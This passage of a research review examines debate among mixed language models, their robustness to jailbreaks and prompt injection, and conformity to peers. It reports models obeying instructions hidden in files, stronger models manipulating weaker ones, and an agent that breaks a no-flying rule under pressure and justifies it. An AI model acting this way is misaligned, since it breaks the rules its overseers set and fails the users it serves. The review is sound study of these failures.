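|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
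| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Across all seven mixed groups and three tests, debate lowered accuracy in 15 cases and raised it in 6. Most standard errors are around two points, so chance could explain many of the smaller changes, but it is less likely to explain the larger ones. For example, a group of one Llama and two Mistrals scored 28.0% on MMLU after debate, below the 34.0% that a single Mistral scored alone.

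The 7-point fall on MMLU for GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals is a fall in the group's score. The two Mistrals can outvote GPT-4o-mini, so the fall doesn't show that the stronger model lost its right answers. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% alone, and most of the gap between that and the group's final score existed before the debate. Three Mistrals debating each other lost 9.2 points, 2.2 more than the mixed group, so the Mistrals may have caused most of the mixed group's fall by changing their own right answers to wrong ones.

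The Llama results are better evidence that a weaker partner does harm. Two Llamas and a Mistral lost 8.0, 8.2 and 6.8 points on the three tests, while three Llamas lost 4.4, 3.8 and 3.4. Replacing the third Llama with a Mistral therefore increased the loss from debate by about 4 points on each test. Any one of these differences could be noise, but all three are in the same direction.

The best result for a mixed group with one strong member came on GSM8K, where accuracy for GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas rose from 88.4% to 92.8%. Three Llamas lost accuracy on the same test, so GPT-4o-mini's presence probably helped a good deal. The mixed group still scored slightly below GPT-4o-mini alone, which reached 93.2%.

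### Right answers turned wrong

Wynn and colleagues also counted how individual members changed their answers. Overall, members switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and this continued in the second round, so the losses weren't only an effect of voting. However, the count combines all members of a group and doesn't show separately what happened to the strongest.

A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in its group shared it. A strong model grouped with two weak ones will often be in that position. Social pressure could explain this, but questions that only one model answers correctly also tend to be harder, so that model may have been unsure from the start.

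The researchers suspected sycophancy, the tendency of models to give answers that please others instead of correct ones. To counter it, they told each model that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and told it to maximise its total. This didn't significantly reduce the number of correct answers that models changed to wrong ones, and in many cases the number went up.

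That is a fairly weak test of sycophancy, because a payoff gives the model no new information about which answer is right, and the original instructions for two of the three tests already called for accuracy. Both versions of the debate prompt also included a request for an "updated" answer, which may itself encourage a model to change something.

*SLMJury* (2026) reports similar losses when small models judge whether other models' answers are right. Qwen3-4B was correct 87.81% of the time alone and 87.04% in a debate among three copies with different randomness settings. The best mixed group, Qwen3-4B and two weaker models, scored 84.52%. Even when the copies disagreed only with each other, a copy that started with the correct verdict was talked out of it in 35% to 40% of cases.

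Mixed groups can also improve a great deal. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave small groups, most of them mixed, puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and one may do either. Members' individual accuracy rose from 35.3% to 77.1% on puzzles with four characters and from 22.7% to 44.9% on puzzles with eight. Part of that rise may have nothing to do with partners, because the models did far more work when discussing every character in turn than when giving their first answer. The researchers didn't test models doing the same step-by-step work alone.

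In these debates, the stronger models were better at recovering from a shared mistake. When most of the group, including the model itself, began with the same wrong answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right 34.4% of the time and GPT-5-mini 30.0%, compared with 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of its groups.

The type of question probably matters too. A model can check a proposed solution to a logic puzzle against every character's statement, much as it can check a sum. One question in CommonSenseQA is what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "disintegrating", "wearing out" and "falling apart". A stronger model can hardly prove that its choice is right, and debate didn't improve any group's score on that test.

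### Finding the expert and using it

Pappu and colleagues studied freer discussions, in which models had no assigned roles and responded in random order. Groups of four models held four rounds of discussion, and a majority vote on their final answers decided the result. The researchers wanted to know whether groups fail because they can't identify the expert or because they don't use its expertise.

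Three of their tasks come from research on human groups. In two, the group ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea, and in the third it ranks four candidates for student president. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers made one member an expert by giving it information the others lacked, such as the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. A group's error is the total number of places by which the items in its ranking are out of position.

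They ran each task with and without telling the group who the expert was, which splits the loss in two:

failure to identify = error when not told − error when told

failure to use = error when told − error of the expert alone

| Task | Group not told | Group told | Expert alone | Four experts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 25.1 | 25.4 | 14.8 | 16.2 |
| Sea | 31.8 | 30.6 | 20.0 | 19.1 |
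| Student president | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

On the moon task, telling the group who the expert was made no difference, and the whole loss of about 10.6 places came from the group's failure to use the expert's knowledge. The sea task gave nearly the same result. On the student president task, failure to identify the expert accounted for a little under half of the loss. In the last column, four members who all had the expert's information did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion isn't harmful in itself.

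Pappu and colleagues also tested groups of newer models on 100 problems from each of five benchmarks. They state that these groups fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member "even when explicitly told who the expert is". Their detailed results don't support that description:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Group not told | Group told | At least one member right at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
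| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The 41.1% is the relative gap, (47.5 − 28.0) / 47.5, between two scores on Humanity's Last Exam. A group that had *not* been told who the expert was scored 28.0%, and a hypothetical group that always picks a member with the right answer, when there is one, would score 47.5%. The best single member, GPT-5, scored 29.0%, only one point more than the actual group.

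Groups that were told which member was the expert did better than their best single model on four of the five benchmarks. This result is less impressive because the researchers used the answer key to choose the expert for each problem. If the other members had copied the expert every time, the group would have reached about the score in the last column. On Humanity's Last Exam, the group recovered 8 of the 19.5 points available.

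On the benchmarks, failing to identify the expert lowered scores by an average of 7.2 points, and failing to use the expert lowered them by 5.9. The paper also prints slightly different group scores, which give averages of 5.6 and 7.0, respectively. Pappu and colleagues conclude that using expertise is the main difficulty. This fits the moon and sea tasks well, but on the benchmarks the two failures seem to lower scores by about the same amount.

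### Compromise

To find out why groups made poor use of their experts, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro label the conversations from the ranking tasks. In one conversation, the expert wanted to rank a portable heater low because the crew would land on the sunlit side of the moon and their spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another member called these points valid, then proposed eighth place as a compromise.

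Pappu and colleagues use the term "integrative compromise" for treating the expert's view as one opinion to balance against the others. On the moon and student president tasks, groups that compromised more did worse relative to their expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and so did groups whose expert conceded more. Groups did better when the other members deferred to the expert. None of these correlations was significant on the sea task. The correlations don't prove that compromise caused the losses, because a group that disagrees more has more occasions to compromise and may be facing a harder discussion.

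Groups of eight fell further short of their expert than groups of two or four, as one would expect if each additional member pulls the group's ranking a little further from the expert's.

This explanation is much less convincing for the benchmarks. A group can put a heater halfway between two proposed positions, but there is no halfway point between options B and D. If a group gets a multiple-choice question wrong, its members must have failed to recognise or accept the right answer for some reason other than compromise.

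### Does compromise protect against sabotage?

Compromise might protect groups from sabotage. In a separate test on the moon and sea tasks, Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to make the group's result worse, but the groups' rankings deteriorated very little. The researchers suggest that averaging dilutes a saboteur's influence as well as an expert's knowledge, so training models to make better use of experts could make them easier to manipulate.

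A simple average would treat an expert and a saboteur alike. Suppose an item belongs in first place and three members put it fifth. If the fourth member is an expert who puts it first, the average is fourth place, so the group makes only a quarter of the possible improvement. If the fourth member is a saboteur who puts it fifteenth, the average is 7.5. The saboteur has moved the item two and a half places in the wrong direction, though that is less than if the group had obeyed it.

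Since the groups lost very little, they probably rejected much of the saboteur's ranking instead of averaging it in. That would have been easy, because the worst possible ranking on the moon task puts the most vital supplies near the bottom, and a model needs no special knowledge to see that this is wrong. A saboteur with a more plausible ranking might have done more damage.

The test also doesn't measure the trade-off directly, because no member was an expert, so no group had to choose between an expert and a saboteur. The researchers didn't check whether the groups that compromised most were the hardest to sabotage, and they ran each version only three times.

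Another of their results better supports a trade-off. They searched automatically for the instruction that would make groups use the expert best on the moon task. The resulting instruction was that the safest strategy is to copy the expert's ranking exactly. It reduced the group's error from 23.2 to 16.8, closing two thirds of the gap to the expert's solo error of 13.6. But a group following this instruction would also copy a compromised expert's ranking exactly.

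A model that can judge its partners' arguments doesn't have to either copy everyone or average everyone. GPT-4.1 learned readily from honest partners and still resisted compromised ones. Across the nine combinations that Nilayam and colleagues tested, the correlation between adopting correct answers and accepting an adversary's wrong ones was only 0.22. Excluding the small Llama-1B test raises it to 0.61, but with eight combinations that could still be chance (p = 0.11). There may be some trade-off between learning from partners and resisting bad ones, but GPT-4.1's results show that a model can largely avoid it, at least in mathematics.

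What protects a group from one saboteur may also fail against several. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one model made a decision after reading the opinions of five others. Most models coped when one or two of the five argued for a wrong answer, but their accuracy fell sharply when three did. Weaker adversaries had less influence than equal ones. Qwen2.5-14B held up better against three adversaries running on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B than against three copies of itself.

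### Why one strong partner seemed so helpful before

These results look much worse than the large gains that Llama-70B and Qwen-7B made with GPT-OSS. Much of the contrast comes from what the researchers compared. Here are six groups, each with one strongest member, judged by a majority of their members' answers:

| Strongest member and partners | Test | Without discussion | After discussion | Strongest member alone |
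|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistral-7B | MMLU | 65.8% | 58.8% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama-8B | GSM8K | 88.4% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2B, 2 Llama-1B | GSM8K | 42.0% | 42.0% | 61.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 2 Llama-70B | MATH-hard | 45.2% | 71.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 3 weaker models | MATH-500 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5, 3 weaker models | Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% |

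All six groups were less accurate than their strongest member, but only the first was less accurate than a vote without discussion. Pappu and colleagues emphasise the shortfall against the strongest member, but discussion improved the accuracy of Pappu's groups on all five benchmarks, by 2 to 14 points, when the control is a vote without discussion, as in Wynn and colleagues' study. Nilayam and colleagues report large controlled gains for the weaker members, which leave out any loss by the stronger one.

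A vote can also be an unusually hard baseline for debate to beat. On GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals scored 90.2% before debating. Each Mistral gets about 34% right alone, and a correct majority needs at least one of them to be right, so a majority could have been right on at most about 68% of the questions. The vote must often have gone to GPT-4o-mini when all three gave different answers. Debate could then add little, and it gave the Mistrals a chance to agree on a wrong answer.

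The share of weak members can't explain why GPT-OSS's group improved so much while GPT-4o-mini's group with the Mistrals got worse, since each had one strong member and two weak ones. GPT-5 was outnumbered three to one, and its group still did nearly as well as GPT-5 alone. But the share does matter within a single set of models. Replacing one Mistral with a second GPT-4o-mini raised the group's MMLU score after debate from 58.8% to 80.8%.

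A pair can do well despite a wide gap. GPT-OSS was 36 points ahead of Llama-70B, and that pair made the largest gain. GPT-4o-mini's lead over Mistral-7B was wider, at 49 points on MMLU, but the more important difference between the pairs is probably that Llama-70B could follow a correct solution when it saw one. Llama-1B mostly couldn't, and Mistral-7B may have had the same trouble, since it is also small and fairly old. A partner that can't follow the stronger model's reasoning keeps repeating its own mistakes, and the stronger model rereads them every round.

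The gap also matters when the stronger models are in the majority. Nilayam and colleagues found that one honest weaker partner did no clear harm to two stronger receivers, and the receivers showed a small, uncertain gain on MuSiQue. But those partners were only 3.5 to 10.8 points behind the receivers. The Mistral model that seemed to harm two Llama models was 15 points behind them on CommonSenseQA, 22 on MMLU and 42 on GSM8K.

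## Are more capable models harder to push into harmful behaviour?

The losses in those mixed groups were wrong answers to test questions, but a developer may also want a stronger model to keep a weaker one from harmful behaviour when somebody attacks the system. The stronger model can do that only if it resists the attack itself, because both models often receive input from the same user, document or web page.

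*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could jailbreak one another, using more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The 29 targets ranged from very small open models to leading closed ones. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts to get a harmful answer to each of 50 requests, and one harmful answer counted as a success. The study used four kinds of attack and kept the best result for each pair, so its figures describe a persistent attacker. It measured capability with MMLU-Pro.

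More capable models were both better attackers and harder targets. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score (rank correlation above 0.84). The highest success rate any attacker reached against a target fell as the target's score rose. It fell slowly among targets scoring below about 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly among targets scoring above that.

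### The capability-gap curve

This pattern suggests that the gap between the two models matters more than the attacker's score alone. To measure the gap, the researchers converted scores to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit:

log-odds(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 62% has 0.490 and a score of 85% has 1.735. The researchers fitted a curve for each target, and the median curve is

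log-odds(attack success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

where the gap is the log-odds of the attacker's score minus the log-odds of the target's score. Three invented pairs show what it predicts:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Log-odds of success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as target | Same as attacker | 0 | −0.79 | 31% |
| 62% | 85% | −1.245 | −2.94 | 5% |
| 85% | 62% | +1.245 | +1.36 | 80% |

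These are illustrations from the median curve, and real models can fall far from it. Still, a partner only as capable as the attacker would give in on almost a third of requests. An attacker would need to score about 72% to have an even chance against a target that scores 62%.

A ten-point lead over the attacker also protects the target more near the top of the scale. The predicted attack success rate is 18% if the attacker scores 40% and the target 50%, but 10% if they score 80% and 90%.

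Some good evidence supports the curve. A version fitted only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. But those reasoning models all scored higher than every attacker, so the test didn't cover cases where a leading model faces an equal or stronger attacker.

The gaps are also uncertain. The researchers tested the open models without step-by-step reasoning and took the closed models' scores from other sources, which may have used more favourable test conditions. If so, the closed models' lead over the attackers looks larger than it is.

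MMLU-Pro is now a poor measure for the best models, as the close scores in NIST's comparison showed. According to the curve, the lowest-scoring of those models (85.5%) would succeed against the highest (90.2%) 17% of the time, and the highest would succeed against the lowest about 50% of the time. This large difference depends on a gap of fewer than five points, some of which could come from how each test was set up.

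Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them. Experts at UK AISI have found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system they have tested, but these jailbreaks have become harder to find. The time an expert needed rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two leading systems released six months apart. AISI attributes this kind of progress to additional safeguards, such as separate models that monitor conversations, so attackers may become less effective as forecast, but because of safeguards rather than because models have overtaken them.

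### Early Llama models

The researchers left the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 out of the median curve because these four targets were so far from the trend. Llama-2-13B scored only about 26% on MMLU-Pro, so an attacker that scores 62% should succeed against it 87% of the time, but it was one of the more robust targets in the study.

Vicuna-13B is based on Llama 2 and scored about the same, at 27%, but was much easier to jailbreak. Two models with a common origin and nearly equal ability can therefore differ greatly in robustness, most likely because of how developers trained them afterwards.

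Panfilov and colleagues think safety training explains all four exceptions. Llama 2 refuses so readily that it sometimes turns down harmless requests, and Llama-3-8B seems to have been trained on examples of attacks, a method called adversarial training. The experiment may also have favoured Llama 2 a little, since the researchers gave every target the safety instructions written for Llama 2. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so a developer who upgrades to a more capable version can't assume it will be as robust as the old one.

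Capability may still make safety training work better. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that larger models weren't consistently more robust without explicit safety training. They needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training, but more computing power for the same benefit. That would explain how robustness can rise with capability at a company that invests in both, but may not at one that doesn't.

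### Stronger models as attackers

The capability that makes a partner hard to manipulate also makes it more dangerous if compromised. In the invented example, the stronger model manipulates the weaker one in 80% of attempts, and the reverse happens in 5%. A compromised stronger partner could therefore draw a weaker model into harmful behaviour as well as wrong answers.

A model's mathematics scores may be a poor guide to how well it can attack other models. In Panfilov's study, attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy than in science and engineering. The researchers suspect that good attackers are good at persuasion, although the correlation doesn't prove it.

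Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek (2025), in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, compared models by size instead of test scores. They ran more than 6,000 exchanges between models with 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters, and three other models rated how harmful the results were. Average harm tended to be higher when the attacker was larger relative to the target, with a correlation of 0.51 between average harm and the logarithm of the ratio of attacker size to target size. Relative size therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in average harm.

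Harm also depended on whether the attacker was willing to attack. The more often an attacker refused, the less harm resulted, with a correlation of −0.93. Average harm varied more between attackers (a variance of 0.18) than between targets (0.10). Panfilov and colleagues deliberately used attackers that wouldn't refuse, so their results show what a stronger model could do once its safety training is gone. A model whose safety training still works may refuse to attack at all, however capable it is.

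Willing attackers also differ widely in effectiveness. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), four reasoning models each attacked nine targets. Grok 3 Mini reached an average harm score of 2.19, but the large Qwen3 235B only 0.55, partly because it often revealed what it was trying to do. When the researchers sent the same harmful requests directly, no target averaged more than 0.56.

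### Large public tests

Tests that use human attackers or prewritten attacks show a much weaker link between capability and robustness. Most of these tests measure both harmful text and harmful actions, such as leaking a password. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the correlation between capability and attack success across 13 models was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3).

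*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar correlation, −0.28, which means capability explains less than a tenth of the variation. The study tested 19 models, without defences, on about 26,000 attacks that hid malicious instructions in the files and program output the models read while doing computer tasks.

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in training, but it doesn't produce a consistent pattern either:

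| Smaller and larger model | Study | Attacks that succeeded, smaller | Attacks that succeeded, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 | Dziemian | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B | Nguyen | 18.7% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B | Nguyen | 29.9% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B | Nguyen | 20.9% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5-Nano, GPT-5 | Nguyen | 8.4% | 26.3% |

GPT-5 often treated the hidden instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out along with the user's request. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the result would usually have been satisfied. Competence may explain part of the difference between the two GPT models, because an attack fails if the model can't carry it out. Without an attack, GPT-5-Nano completed 65.0% of tasks and GPT-5 92.5%. That gap seems too small to explain why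 attacks succeeded three times as often against GPT-5.

Even the order within one model family can change from test to test. Dziemian and colleagues found Haiku 4.5 the least robust of the three Claude 4.5 models, but *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) ranked it the most secure of 34 models. In that test, size had no meaningful effect on security. More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th.

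Bazinska and colleagues found that reasoning before answering made most of the models they tested more secure, though not the smallest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes the competition behind the weak correlation in AISI's report, found little or no benefit from reasoning. In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning lowered the success rate of multi-message attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by 45 percentage points. The effect probably depends on how developers train a model to use its reasoning.

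Cisco also found that a model's resistance to a single prompt was a poor guide to its resistance over a conversation. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18.1% of the time with one prompt and 73.4% over several prompts. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.7% and 24.7%. A debate partner reads several rounds of messages, so a single-prompt test could make it look much safer than it is.

Panfilov and colleagues may have found a clear trend when these studies didn't because their targets covered a very wide range of ability, from models scoring about 16% on MMLU-Pro to the leading models. The public competitions mostly compared leading models, whose differences in safety training can outweigh their smaller differences in ability. Nguyen and colleagues also tested small models, so the range of ability doesn't explain their results. However, their attacks were prewritten and succeeded only if the model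 was able to carry out the request. Panfilov and colleagues also left out the four Llama exceptions when they calculated their trend, which makes it look more regular than it is.

Anthropic's newer and stronger models resisted attacks better in the company's own 2026 tests. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's May system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for attacks on models using a web browser. Without additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. These models differ in age and training as well as capability. Adding safeguards to Opus 4.8 lowered its rate to 0.5%, well below the rate for Mythos Preview without them.

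No attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

Simple instructions can help older and weaker models too. Nguyen and colleagues chose attacks and tasks on which models were especially vulnerable, then told five models not to follow instructions hidden in the material they read. The attacks' average success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%, although the instructions made one of the Gemma models noticeably worse at its tasks. A developer worried about a weaker model may get more protection from a change like this than from adding a stronger model to correct it.

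### When one attack reaches both models

If the weaker model and its partner read the same malicious document, the partner helps only if it resists attacks that the weaker model doesn't. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by trying successful attacks from their competition on other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A partner as robust as Opus could therefore recognise many of the attacks that work on a weaker model.

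However, the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus also succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. An attack that gets past the most robust partner will therefore often get past the weaker one too. The researchers tested each model alone, so these rates could be higher or lower when two models interact.

AISI warns that a more capable system can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that its weaker monitor doesn't. The system can then respond to a harmful request that the monitor can't read.

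### Safety under task pressure

Models can break safety rules even when nobody attacks them. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave models tasks that were difficult or impossible to complete within the rules. In one, a traveller urgently needed to reach Tokyo by 9:00, but the rules prohibited flying. The agent checked the trains, found that even the fastest would arrive five hours late, and decided to book a flight as an exception. When the request wasn't urgent, the agent explained that no permitted route was available.

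The researchers measured the average share of rules that each model followed. They also had GPT-4o rate how elaborately the models justified breaking rules, from 0 to 5:

| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Change (points) | Excuse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | −10.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | −13.0 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | −3.4 | 3.5 |
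| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | −22.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | −16.6 | 4.6 |

Jiang and Tang conclude that advanced reasoning speeds up the decline, because capable models use it to justify breaking the rules. The two strongest models did produce the most elaborate excuses and lose the most points. But they still followed more of the rules under pressure than the other models did, and more than the weaker models did under low pressure. They also started with higher scores. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B each lost a little under a quarter, Gemini lost about a third, and Llama-3-70B lost only 8%, despite its fairly elaborate excuses.

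The excuse scores are also uncertain, because GPT-4o was the judge and gave its own excuses the highest score. A weak model may also break a rule simply because it has forgotten the rule, in which case it would have nothing to excuse. The results suggest that capable models can reason their way into breaking a rule, but they are weaker evidence that capable models do so more often than weak ones.

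This matters when a stronger model is paired with a weaker one, because the weaker model could adopt the stronger model's excuse and break the same rule. Jiang and Tang didn't test pairs, but they tried some remedies that resemble a second opinion. When GPT-4o reviewed its own plan before acting, it followed slightly fewer rules under pressure, 52.9% instead of 54.5%. In preliminary tests, a separate verifier that checked the plan improved results by only 3.2%. Keeping urgent messages and failed attempts away from the part of the system that plans raised the share of rules Gemini followed from 46.8% to 55.8%, but GPT-4o improved by less than two points.

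## What makes a model give up a correct answer to its peers?

A model may change its answer because a partner's message exposes a mistake, or just because the partner disagrees. These causes are hard to separate in live debates, where the partners' messages vary from one question to the next, so many researchers write the messages themselves. The model answers a question alone, then answers it again after seeing invented answers attributed to several peers. The psychologist Solomon Asch ran a similar test on people in the 1950s and found that many abandoned a correct judgment when a unanimous group contradicted them. Researchers use his word, conformity, for models too.

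Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, gave this test to 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. In most runs the models had to answer at once, without working anything out. These are the average shares of correct answers that they changed to the peers' wrong answer:

| What the peers wrote | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
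|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong answers, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four identical wrong answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The same, each "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| The same, each with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Some of these answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. On GPQA the models averaged only 37%. A model that could reliably answer 16% of the questions and guessed among four options on the rest would score about that, and 57% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. To reduce this problem, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at correct answers that a model had already kept against one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still reversed 14.7% of those answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

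Claiming certainty made the wrong answer less persuasive on all three tests, and for at least 21 of the 23 models on each. Giving a reason added at most about three points to the effect of a plain wrong answer, and almost nothing on GPQA. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models treat a reason as evidence, but the reason in their script was that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", which contains no evidence. The experiment shows that an empty justification is slightly more persuasive than none, but it can't show how persuasive a detailed false argument would be.

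### Competence and size

Models that scored higher on MMLU gave up fewer of their correct answers when four peers were wrong (a correlation of −0.64). The number of parameters a model uses for each token had almost no correlation with how many it gave up (+0.01). Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, lost 6.0% of its correct MMLU answers, and Apertus, with 70 billion, lost 19.5%. Yi-1.5-34B and Seed-OSS-36B are nearly the same size but were close to opposite ends of the range, losing 1.8% and 58.5%.

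The link with competence was even stronger across subjects. When Hussain and Nielbo averaged the results of all 23 models for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, conformity fell as accuracy rose (correlation −0.92). Yi-1.5-34B, the steadiest model on both multiple-choice tests, gave up 63.0% of its correct answers on SimpleQA, where a model has to remember facts because it can't work them out. The researchers conclude that conformity depends on what a model can verify for itself.

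Size may still matter indirectly, since larger models can usually solve more questions. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve models, some much smaller than any in the other study. On a line-comparison task, models with up to 4 billion parameters were right 48% of the time when answering alone, while those with at least 27 billion were right 96% of the time. The five models that conformed in more than 32% of cases all had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The paper also cites an earlier comparison of Qwen2 models, in which a measure of independence rose from 19.6% at 7 billion parameters to 57.6% at 72 billion. But in another study it cites, larger models that read images were as easy to sway as small ones on questions at the limit of their ability. A stronger model may therefore resist pressure on questions that only the weaker model finds hard, but be swayed on those it finds hard itself.

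Even the best current models can be swayed by their peers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on choosing words for sentences. All six shifted towards the peers' word when it was plausible, but none shifted by more than two percentage points when it was far-fetched.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) found no link between capability and conformity, but it measured whether agents hid an assigned opinion rather than whether they gave up a correct answer. Groups of 20 agents discussed policies such as a compulsory return to the office. Sixteen agents in each group were told to oppose the policy privately and to try to fit in. The study used keywords to count how many of these opponents made neutral or supportive public statements. The share ranged from 64% for GPT-4o-mini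 to 94% for Kimi-K2.7, and its rank correlation with capability was 0.07 (p = 0.87).

Keeping quiet about an assigned opinion is different from giving up a correct answer. Eight models are also too few to rule out a link, because a correlation of 0.07 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.7 to +0.7. Even a link as strong as the one between accuracy and conformity on MMLU would be missed more than half the time with eight models.

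### Resisting bad advice and accepting good advice

A developer could stop conformity completely by telling a model never to change its answer, but then no partner could correct it. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured two rates. *Resistance* is the share of correct answers that a model keeps when all four peers give the same wrong answer. *Receptivity* is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when all four give the right one. (It resembles the reception that Nilayam and colleagues measured with real partners, but here the peers are scripted and unanimous.)

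They tried six ways of reducing conformity, four of them from earlier research. These are the results on MMLU:

| What the researchers changed | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| One peer gives a different wrong answer | 76.4% | 55.9% |
| Told to focus on the question and ignore how peers put their answers | 80.0% | 53.8% |
| Told that it is a confident, independent expert | 79.4% | 50.1% |
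| Told to change only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% |
| Told to reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8% | 44.3% |
| Told to work through the question step by step | 77.5% | 61.8% |

In every row but the last, the gain in resistance came with a loss of receptivity. The first six rows lie close to a straight line (R² = 0.88), as they do on the other two tests. This line is the "frontier" in the paper's title. The researchers tried to escape it with the instruction to change only for a specific reason, but failed. They explain that a model answering at once has only its own answer and its peers' answers to go on. An instruction can make it favour one over the other, but gives it no information about which is right.

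Whether such a defence is worth having depends on who the peers are. The instruction to reconsider raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3, so its effect on accuracy is roughly

change in accuracy = 7.9% × (only the model right) − 15.3% × (only the peers right)

The instruction helps overall only if cases where only the model is right are nearly twice as common as cases where only its peers are right. For a weaker model, an honest, stronger partner is more often the only one that is right. When Llama-70B is paired with GPT-OSS-120B, only Llama is right in 2.0% of cases and only GPT-OSS in 38.1%, so the instruction would lower Llama's accuracy by nearly 6 points if the same rates applied. The instruction could only help against peers that are always wrong. A developer who adds it to protect a weak model from attack may therefore lose much of the benefit of a strong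 partner.

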